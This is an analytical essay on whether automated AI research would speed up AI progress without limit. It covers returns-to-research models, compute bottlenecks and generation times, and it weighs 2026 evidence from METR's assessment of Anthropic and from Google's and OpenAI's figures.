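MacAskill also argued that influence has grown over time because knowledge has. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how to protect humanity's future. If people keep learning, our successors should be able to do more good than we can, so it may be better to save money for them.

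Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that the tiny starting probability takes for granted that humanity survives, which is exactly what people who believe in the hinge doubt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. If they are, a given person's chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is 1 in 7,700. The overall chance is therefore at least

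0.10 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000.

That is still small, but it is 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure. The error is to divide by the average number of future people rather than average the chances across possible futures. A few enormous possible futures dominate the average number of people, while short futures dominate the average chance. Mogensen also found the distinction between spending and investing unclear. Persuading people to care about future generations, for example, seems to be both.

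Neither calculation quite fits the question of 2030, because events could settle who controls AI for several centuries without making this the most influential moment in history. MacAskill considered a narrower claim about the next 1,000 years, which is a better starting point. If one short period in those 1,000 years is decisive and every year is equally likely, the chance that it falls in the four years from 2027 to 2030 is 0.4%. Raising that to 10% would take evidence about 28 times as likely if those years are decisive as if they aren't. This is a demanding standard, but evidence about AI could meet it.

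MacAskill himself saw one strong reason to treat the present as special. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10 billion billion times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth therefore has to slow down, and we live in an unusually fast period, when dangerous inventions are more likely to appear. But the fast period could last for centuries, so this isn't a reason to single out the 2020s.

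By 2025 he had largely changed his mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he said that working out what is causing a particular change had predicted the spread of COVID-19, solar power and AI better than assuming that long-run patterns will continue. He also argued that spending on AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once, so the next five to ten years should bring unusually fast progress. He admitted that his comparison was informal and that expert forecasters with good records mostly disagreed with him. His change of mind weakens the statistical argument, but there is still reason to ask for a lot of evidence from anyone who names a decisive year.

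### Three companies in 2029

Suppose that in 2029 three American companies own the only AI systems that can do AI research without people, and that none of them has tried to seize power. These views suggest different answers about whether the course would still be open, although none of the sources discusses this exact case.

| View | What the companies' position in 2029 settles | What people could still change in 2035 |
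|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of influence (Kulveit and colleagues) | Nothing by itself | Ownership, taxes and the companies' political power, while governments still depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers |
| Lock-in escape velocity (Forethought) | Possibly a great deal, if the companies use their lead to secure a longer one | Almost everything if they don't, and very little if they do |
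| Determinism (Barnett and colleagues) | Who profits first | How governments regulate AI and share out the wealth, but not whether AI replaces human labour |
| Doubts about inevitability (Fisher and Severini) | Less than the companies may claim | Even the pace and direction of AI development, if governments don't assume these are beyond their control |
| Doubts about the hinge (MacAskill in 2020) | Probably not the long-run future | Most of what matters, with better knowledge than people had in 2029 |

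The right remedy also depends on which view is correct. If the danger is that one company turns a short lead into a permanent one, a government could break up the three companies, or help new ones catch up, so that no company gets far enough ahead. If the danger is that people gradually lose influence, these measures could make it worse, because nine companies would compete harder than three, and competition pushes each of them to replace people with AI. A government that broke up the companies in 2030 might find in 2035 that none of them could take over, but that all of them, and the government itself, needed its citizens less.

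## Whether automated AI research would keep speeding up

The forecasts for 2027 assume that AI progress will keep getting faster once AI does the research, while Naam expects this feedback loop to die out. In economists' fairly simple model of the disagreement, better AI does more research, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Progress keeps speeding up only if the first effect is stronger.

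### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI companies. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The central equation is

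d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, meaning the algorithms, data and code but not the chips, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. *E* is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress extra researchers bring. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the speed. Duplicated work should push λ below 1. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve the software at half the percentage rate once it is twice as good.

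A company that relies on people therefore has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. If the pace holds steady, the returns ratio, *r* = λ/β, is the number of times the software doubles each time research effort doubles.

Now suppose AI does all the research. If a software improvement halves the cost of running a model, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Effort is then proportional to software quality, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* depends on the number of chips. Putting that into the equation gives

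d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × (*kA*)^λ = *cA*^(1+ε)

Here *c* is a constant, equal to *k*^λ, and ε (epsilon) is λ − β, the returns to effort minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The percentage growth rate is *cA*^ε. If ε is above 0, which happens exactly when *r* is above 1, better software raises the growth rate itself. Each doubling is then shorter than the last by the same factor, so the curve becomes infinite after a finite time,

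*T* = 1/(ε*g*),

where *g* is the growth rate at the start.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work through an example with Chan and colleagues' central values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These make *r* about 1.39 and ε 0.39. Software quality starts out doubling every 4.5 months, which is a growth rate of 0.693/4.5, or 0.154 a month (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). The model blows up after

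1/(0.39 × 0.154) ≈ 16.7 months.

Li and colleagues say this is an illustration, not a forecast. In their example, the software after 12 months is about 26 times as good as at the start, compared with 6 times if it had kept doubling every 4.5 months. After 16 months it is about 4,000 times as good, compared with 12 times.

Chan and colleagues use the same values to calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so a year's worth at today's pace would take five weeks. This figure is close to the time until the blow-up in Li and colleagues' version only by coincidence. Chan and colleagues treat 4.5 months as the actual length of the first doubling. In Li and colleagues' version, it is the doubling time at the starting pace, and because growth speeds up along the way, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If it took the full 4.5, the blow-up would come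 after 19 months.

Both calculations start when AI takes over all of the research, so the 17 months don't begin today. Both also start the loop at roughly today's pace, which may be too slow. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and a model uses very roughly 500,000 to do a researcher's daily work. From these figures, Chan and colleagues estimate the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. A company that went from thousands of researchers to millions might speed up its research a lot at once if it also had the chips for their experiments.

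The λ value of 1.40 is odd because duplicated work should keep λ at or below 1. At 1.40, doubling the researchers would multiply the pace by 2.6. Perhaps the data leave out some of the growth in research effort. If λ is really 1 and *r* is still 1.39, ε falls to 0.28 and the blow-up moves from 16.7 months to about 23. So *r* determines whether the curve blows up, but the date also depends on λ.

### When r is below 1

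If *r* is exactly 1, the software keeps doubling at a steady pace. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is 0.8, β is still 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would then take about seven and a half years, compared with less than four at a steady pace.

Even so, progress could jump in a single year when a company first replaced thousands of people with millions of AI researchers, and slow down only afterwards.

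Companies could also weaken the loop by giving some of the AI researchers other work, such as safety. In Li and colleagues' model, diverting a constant share of them only delays the blow-up. If half the researchers always worked on something else, the blow-up would come after about 44 months instead of 16.7. To slow growth to an ordinary exponential, the share would have to keep rising, reaching 47% when the software was ten times as good and 85% when it was a thousand times as good. Even then, safety research might not keep up with the software, because it may have worse returns.

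### How people estimate r

Nobody has measured *r* for fully automated research, because no company has fully automated it. The most-used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Epoch AI published in November 2025. They looked at the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Roughly speaking, if that number doubled while the field's software doubled 1.4 times, *r* was 1.4.

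The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% ranges are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which the loop slows down.

To show how this uncertainty affects the date, Li and colleagues use a probability distribution for *r* that matches the range from 0.73 to 2.09, again only as an illustration. It gives a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. If *r* is above 1, the median time to the blow-up is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The long waits come from values of *r* just above 1, where each doubling takes only slightly less time than the last. They are likely enough to make the average wait infinite, even though every value above 1 eventually leads to a blow-up.

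Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, which is why they want experiments. Companies were rapidly adding computing power in the same years, which probably makes *r* look too high, because some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from the added computing power. The transformer, for example, brings large gains to models trained with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains to models trained with little. If computing power stopped growing, the same researchers might achieve less.

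Most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which have been important recently, and this makes *r* look too low. Counting papers could cause an error in either direction, depending on whether the number of researchers in neighbouring fields, whose work also helped, grew faster or slower than the number of people counted.

*A* itself is also a problem, because the estimates measure how cheaply a company can train a model to a given level, while the loop depends on how much research the models then do. Cheaper training lets a company build a cleverer model, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a cleverer one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the two rise in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. They point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, gains in capability would help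 more than this assumption allows. Ord notes that versions in which AI only gets cheaper to run describe a "labour explosion", with ever more copies of the same mind, and that an actual explosion of intelligence has yet to be modelled.

The difference matters most when AI can do only part of the research. If people still have to do 5% of the work, and nothing can substitute for it, research can't go more than 20 times as fast, however many copies of the AI the company runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models better software as both getting more research out of each chip and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. The standard model leaves out the second effect because it assumes that people have nothing left to do.

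Finally, *r* may not stay constant. Chan and colleagues accept that it must fall below 1 at some point, because software will run into physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those limits are. Other curves that predicted runaway growth have fitted past data well and then failed. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve to 1,000 to 2,000 years of world population data, and that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

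### When experiments need more chips

Automated AI researchers can think of ideas very quickly, but they need chips to test them. If a company has a million times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers may be waiting for results.

How much a shortage of computing power matters depends on how easily labour can replace it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips, for instance by designing better experiments, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits how much extra labour can speed up progress. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a case in which σ is about 0.83 and an unlimited supply of "superintelligent God-like AIs" would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

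*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Over the decade to 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, that would suggest one can easily replace the other. The paper's estimate, from 27 yearly observations, is 2.58, which makes it more likely that automated research would keep speeding up.

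They then repeated the estimate, replacing computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, because an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a huge one. As the models grew, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A value of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

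The table shows how much research would speed up in each case if labour increased but computing power didn't. It gives the two inputs equal weight at the start and leaves out duplicated work.

| How well labour replaces computing power | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first estimate) | 4.6 times as fast | 35 | about 320,000 |
| σ = 1 (the square-root rule in Cotra's calculation) | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
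| σ = 0.83 (Davidson's case) | 2.8 | 6 | 24 |
| σ = 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cases are fairly similar for a tenfold increase in labour but very different for a millionfold one. A modest speed-up at today's AI companies would therefore fit almost any value of σ and be weak evidence about what would happen later.

Whitfill and Wu also work out when the loop can explode. If σ is above 1, the old condition that *r* must be above 1 still applies. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's part of the returns counts, because the number of chips isn't increasing. With Chan and colleagues' central values, and with 1.40 taken as the combined return to labour and computing power, labour's weight would have to be more than 1.01/1.40, or 72%, for an explosion. At the equal weights in the table, progress would slow down. If σ is below 1, the loop explodes only if ideas get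 easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

Neither estimate of σ deserves much confidence. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate depends heavily on how they calculate the price of computing power. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1.

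The most hopeful reply from people who expect an explosion is that small experiments may be enough. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. If AI keeps getting better at this, the same chips will keep yielding more useful results, though nothing changes if AI is no better at it than people are. Chan and colleagues think the existing data aren't enough to tell whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

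Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* adds that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and could continue to do so. Whitfill and Wu would answer that better algorithms improve the experiment and the full-sized model equally. The effect depends partly on how companies use the saved compute. A company that keeps its models the same size can run more experiments on them, but if it uses the saved compute for more ambitious models, experiments that match those models in scale will be as scarce as before.

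Computing power per researcher has changed by several orders of magnitude, and neither computing power nor research labor has become a hard limit yet. This is good evidence against the doubters' view that σ is low for computing power in general, but weaker evidence about large experiments, whose number may have changed much less.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers shortages of chips for running the AI researchers and training the next model, as well as for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. Under that assumption, if computing power stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep AI progress at its old pace.

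### The time it takes to go round the loop

A company has to build a new AI system before the system can do any research, and training runs can take three months or more. In the standard model, however, every improvement feeds back into research immediately. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time, and he argues that people who model intelligence explosions have neglected it.

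Suppose each generation takes six months and, on some scale, each system's capability is the square of its predecessor's. Starting from 10, capability reaches 100 after six months, 10,000 after a year, and 10 quadrillion after two years. This is much faster than exponential growth. But capability is still finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true however big the improvements are, as long as the generation time can't fall below some minimum.

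A true singularity needs infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to be finite. Ord proves that there is a singularity if and only if this happens and capability grows without limit. The size of the improvements hardly matters. If the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, the total time is infinite, and even astronomically large improvements don't produce a singularity. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total is finite, and there is a singularity even if the *n*th generation adds only 1/*n* to capability.

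Someone who tracked only the doubling time might expect a singularity that never comes. In the example with squares, each six-month generation contains twice as many doublings as the one before, so the average doubling time halves every six months and approaches zero.

Ord also finds this in-between kind of growth in models without separate generations, for example when d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A* × log *A*. This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. It is a narrow case, and researchers duplicating work or new ideas becoming harder to find could easily prevent it. A minimum generation time is a much more likely reason for the curve to stay finite.

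Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the standard model, so that improvements take three months to reach the AI researchers. With *r* at 1.39 there is then no blow-up, but that shouldn't reassure anyone much, because in the long run the total number of doublings itself doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was 1,000 times as good as at the start would be a million times as good 6.4 months later, and a trillion times as good 6.4 months after that.

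Ord thinks it quite plausible that the acceleration would be temporary. In this scenario, progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, the time between AI generations falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time can't fall any further, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, and eventually it levels off. How much progress speeds up therefore depends on how short a generation can get. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

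He also warns that a singularity can be an artifact of how progress is measured. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on some kind of task, its average time between failures would become infinite, even though its success rate had only risen to 100%. METR's time horizon could similarly become infinite while the AI was still bad at things the tests leave out, such as learning on the job.

### Why the date stays uncertain as it gets closer

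The standard model gives a single date because it treats progress as smooth. Li and colleagues instead model progress as separate ideas that arrive at random times. Each idea improves the software by a set percentage, and better software makes the next idea likely to come sooner. A blow-up is still certain if *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but its date now depends on when the ideas happen to arrive. The table uses the same values as the 16.7-month example.

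| Each idea makes the software | Average time to blow-up | 90% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Almost none |
| 10% better | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Twice as good | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Ten times as good | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

If progress comes from hundreds of small ideas, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, but if it comes from a few big ones, a single delay can add months. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, because there is no agreed definition of a single idea.

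As the blow-up approaches, the error in forecasting its date shrinks in days but not as a share of the time left, even for someone who knows every number in the model. This is because after each idea, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole. If each idea doubles the software, for example, the 90% range runs from about half the average wait until the blow-up to 1.7 times as long, whether that wait is 19 months or one month.

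Waiting for a clearer forecast is therefore risky. Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the blow-up. If each idea doubles the software, the government has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the example, the expected doubling time begins at 4.5 months, so the government would have had to start before AI took over the research.

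It may also be hard to tell that the loop has started to accelerate. Li and colleagues imagine an idealized observer who knows the starting pace, knows how strong any acceleration would be, and sees each idea arrive. This observer must distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth with at most a 5% chance of error. If each idea makes the software 1% better, the observer needs about 6.6 months on average, which leaves another ten months before the blow-up. If each idea doubles the software, the observer needs about 17 months, which leaves less than two. By that time, research would already be more than ten times as fast as at the start. Real observers see far fewer of the ideas, although anyone with access to a company could also look for more direct signs, such as how much of the research AI is doing.

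## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

On 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this assessment on inside access to the company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

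The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. METR was unsure how far it applies to other work, and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

### Where the factor of two comes from

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If 1.9 is right, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two at the old pace.

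The confidence interval accounts only for random error in one method of analysis, so it is narrower than the range METR got by trying other methods, which runs from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9.

The case for acceleration depends heavily on models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. Using only the public models, someone could argue that Claude Mythos was a single big jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed.

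METR's data are evidence against a jump with no change of pace. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Because the jump may not repeat, the lasting speed-up may be only 1.63 times. If so, and if AI caused 80% of it, AI's part is 1.63^0.8, or about 1.5, instead of 1.7.

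The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the data may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make 1.9 too high. Another possible explanation it gives is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so the rivals' scores distort the comparison.

The index can also miss the abilities that matter most for research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes an internal model that scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the index, or about a month's progress. But on Anthropic's test of whether a model could substitute for its researchers, it scored much higher than the earlier Mythos Preview, which got 54.8%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built the model for research and left out many general skills. If companies build more such models, a general index will become a worse guide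 to how fast the research loop is moving.

METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration is a judgement, which METR calls substantially uncertain. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". So any speed-up AI had caused by October came mostly from helping people work faster.

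Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. METR took no payment from Anthropic other than free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

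On the other hand, METR doesn't seem to have found what it hoped or expected to find. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had also been reluctant to announce a doubling. Brinsa notes that the company thought its private August estimate of just under two times was more likely to be too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

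### Google's steady pace and OpenAI's sudden improvement

By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in Google's AI progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. According to a summary that month in Decrypt, a technology news site, Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

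In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International, which reported the interview, took him to mean that AI was helping to build its successors.

The two statements can both be true. Suppose ideas had become so much harder to find that Google's researchers, working without AI, would have made only 70% as much progress as the year before. If AI made up the other 30%, it would have been a major factor in the gains without changing the pace. Naam expects this to happen in general. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind, since Google released more of them after the October report. And Google has reason to sound calm in a safety report and impressive in an interview. Until it publishes newer figures, the measured trend deserves more weight than Kavukcuoglu's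 remark.

A different kind of evidence comes from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which it published on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, after the first stage of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these figures that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

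The usual scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the compute used to train it, would have predicted a slowdown. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 10%, a loss of 1 falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73. The drops are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, so a company that multiplies its compute at a steady rate lowers its loss by a little less each time.

By the same rule, more compute alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold acceleration. If a fourfold increase in compute each year had produced the old rate of decline, a rate seven times as fast would need compute to grow by 4^7, or about 16,000 times, each year. Better methods or better data must have caused much of the acceleration, but these needn't have come from AI. If OpenAI had neglected pretraining while it concentrated on reasoning models, for example, some of the rapid improvement could have come from people returning to pretraining.

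A sevenfold increase in how fast loss falls also does not mean that OpenAI's research is going seven times as fast. Nobody knows how much a given drop in loss improves useful ability, and a single good idea could produce a large drop.

| Company | Measure | Earlier period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Combined score on many tests, including unreleased models | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
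| Google | Its own capability index | Its earlier trend | No significant speed-up by October 2026 |
| OpenAI | How well its models predict its own code after pretraining | 2022 to 2025 | Loss falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 |

The companies are measuring different things. Anthropic's and Google's measures are the most alike, but even their results don't contradict each other, because one company can speed up while another doesn't. The starting date also affects the results, so a company whose progress sped up in 2024, as OpenAI's did, could look steady in 2026 even if it were moving as fast as Anthropic. A proper comparison would require scoring all three companies' internal models on the same tests over the same dates.

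### Why faster coding doesn't mean equally faster research

Some of the most striking figures concern code, and a company can write code much faster without doing research much faster. Suppose a research project takes ten days, and half of that is coding. If AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes five days. The total speed has doubled, and it can't rise any further unless something speeds up or replaces the other half of the work. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the project takes

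5 + 5/8 ≈ 5.6 days,

which is about 1.8 times as fast as before.

A similar calculation applies to Anthropic, which reports that the share of its research and development led by Claude reached 26% in August. If people still lead the other 74%, and that part takes them as long as it used to, the company does 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work as people could do alone. This holds whether Claude took over work that people used to do or added work that nobody would otherwise have done.

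That is far below Ajeya Cotra's inference from METR's result that Anthropic's researchers must be doing four to ten times as much work. To reach four times, AI would also have to make people about three times as fast at the work they still lead (0.74 × 4 ≈ 3). To reach ten, it would have to make them more than seven times as fast. Speedups that large are possible, because "led by people" includes tasks where Claude does most of the typing, but they would be hard to achieve, which suggests that something besides AI labour contributed to the faster pace. This is only a rough check, since Anthropic's percentages may not correspond to hours of human work.

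The eightfold rise in code that Anthropic reported is hard to interpret. If coding were half the work and every project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double the code people finish in a day. An eightfold rise therefore means that coding used to be nearly all of the work, that each project now uses more code, or that the code has become more verbose.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the rise still implies a large uplift, though others at METR disagree. If a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, all the standard economic models Kwa tried put the uplift from coding agents alone above 2 for an Anthropic researcher.

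A simple version of the argument uses the square-root rule from Cotra's calculation, with code and everything else as the two equal inputs. Eight times the code with the same amount of everything else then gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research. If coding has only a quarter of the weight, the multiple is 8^0.25, or about 1.7. If AI's code is also twice as wordy, so that the real increase is fourfold, the two multiples drop to 2 and about 1.4. The rise in code is decent evidence that AI helps Anthropic's researchers substantially, but it is consistent with both a useful assistant and the start of an intelligence explosion.

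### Asking people how much AI helps them

Companies also ask their staff how much faster AI makes them. The answers are unreliable, partly because people are bad at judging this. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 real tasks, with AI allowed on only some of them. Afterwards they thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks had taken them 19% longer with AI.

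AI has improved a lot since then, and METR (2026) found signs in later trials that newer models do speed programmers up. But by then the trials had become unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. They stayed out of the study or held back the tasks where AI would have helped most, so the measured benefit is too small. The people who overestimated AI's help in 2025 might now be closer to the truth, but this has become harder to check.

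Another problem is that people may mean different things by the same number. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish in one day jobs that would have taken four days by hand. If most of those jobs were extra charts and side experiments that nobody would have done by hand, the value of the researcher's work has risen by a factor somewhere between 1 and 4, depending on how much the extra jobs are worth.

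Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a fourfold uplift would mean, after Anthropic appeared to endorse that figure. The company would have to be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The author thought this very unlikely. By November, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about 12 times in informal polls. Models had improved by then, but I'd want to know how many of those people were thinking of the trade Redwood describes.

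The surveys can also err in the other direction. In February 2026 Anthropic used one to argue that its model was not close to automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small sample. METR recommended asking more people, changing the framing and offering finer-grained answers.

Records of what people did with AI may be a better source. METR's Amy Deng examined 5,305 transcripts of METR technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to METR's *Notes*. Without relying on anyone's memory, a researcher can use transcripts to estimate how long each job would have taken by hand. But these estimates give only an upper limit on the productivity gain, because transcripts don't show which jobs people would have skipped without AI.

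### Choosing experiments and judging ideas

To speed up research beyond coding, AI has to get better at deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. In each test, a model or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, to separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming.

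Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, meaning it needed about 43% as much compute to make the same progress. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, the models of nine months earlier would have needed about three and a half times as much compute as the best expert attempts.

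This matters because a shortage of chips for experiments is one of the main reasons to doubt that automated research would keep speeding up. If a company's AI picked all its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as its people had, the effect would be much like having 2.3 times as many chips to run experiments on. But there were only eight tasks, and the recruited experts may not be as good at choosing experiments as researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI, who also know which ideas their company has already tried.

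*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update on public models, published on 20 November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In METR's original time-horizon graph, from March 2025, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled about every seven months. On the more recent trend, it doubles about every four months.

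Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results conflict with *TasteVal* less than they seem to. In *TasteVal*, somebody else had already set the problem, and choosing better experiments measurably improved the results. Designing a useful test of AI requires deciding what is worth measuring, and nobody can score that decision automatically. A company needs both skills, but it needs far fewer people to set goals than to pursue them. AI could therefore speed up research a great deal even if it were useless at setting goals, until that became the slowest part of the work.

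There is a similar gap within coding. METR's *Notes* from March report that maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. This is a reason not to read too much into scores on well-specified tasks, including the ones behind the factor of two. But it affects the estimate of the acceleration less than the estimate of the level. If half of AI's successes were worthless both before and after October 2025, the pace could still have doubled.

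METR's update is also not direct evidence that research has sped up. A time horizon that keeps doubling every four months is rapid progress at a steady rate, and the earlier change from seven months to four could have had other causes, such as reasoning training. METR finds the rate harder to measure as tasks get longer, because it would be very expensive to pay people to spend months on each task to time it.

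### Other explanations for the faster pace

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest explanation for why its models improved faster. Compute could still have contributed, because Anthropic also uses it for experiments and could have moved some of it from other work to the research that makes its models more capable. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

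Hiring alone probably doesn't explain the acceleration. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace without extra compute takes at least four times the research labour. To get that from hiring, Anthropic would have needed at least four times as many researchers as its old growth rate would have given it, all about as productive as its existing staff. METR saw the headcount figures and still judged that most of the acceleration came from AI. Hiring could easily account for part of the rest.

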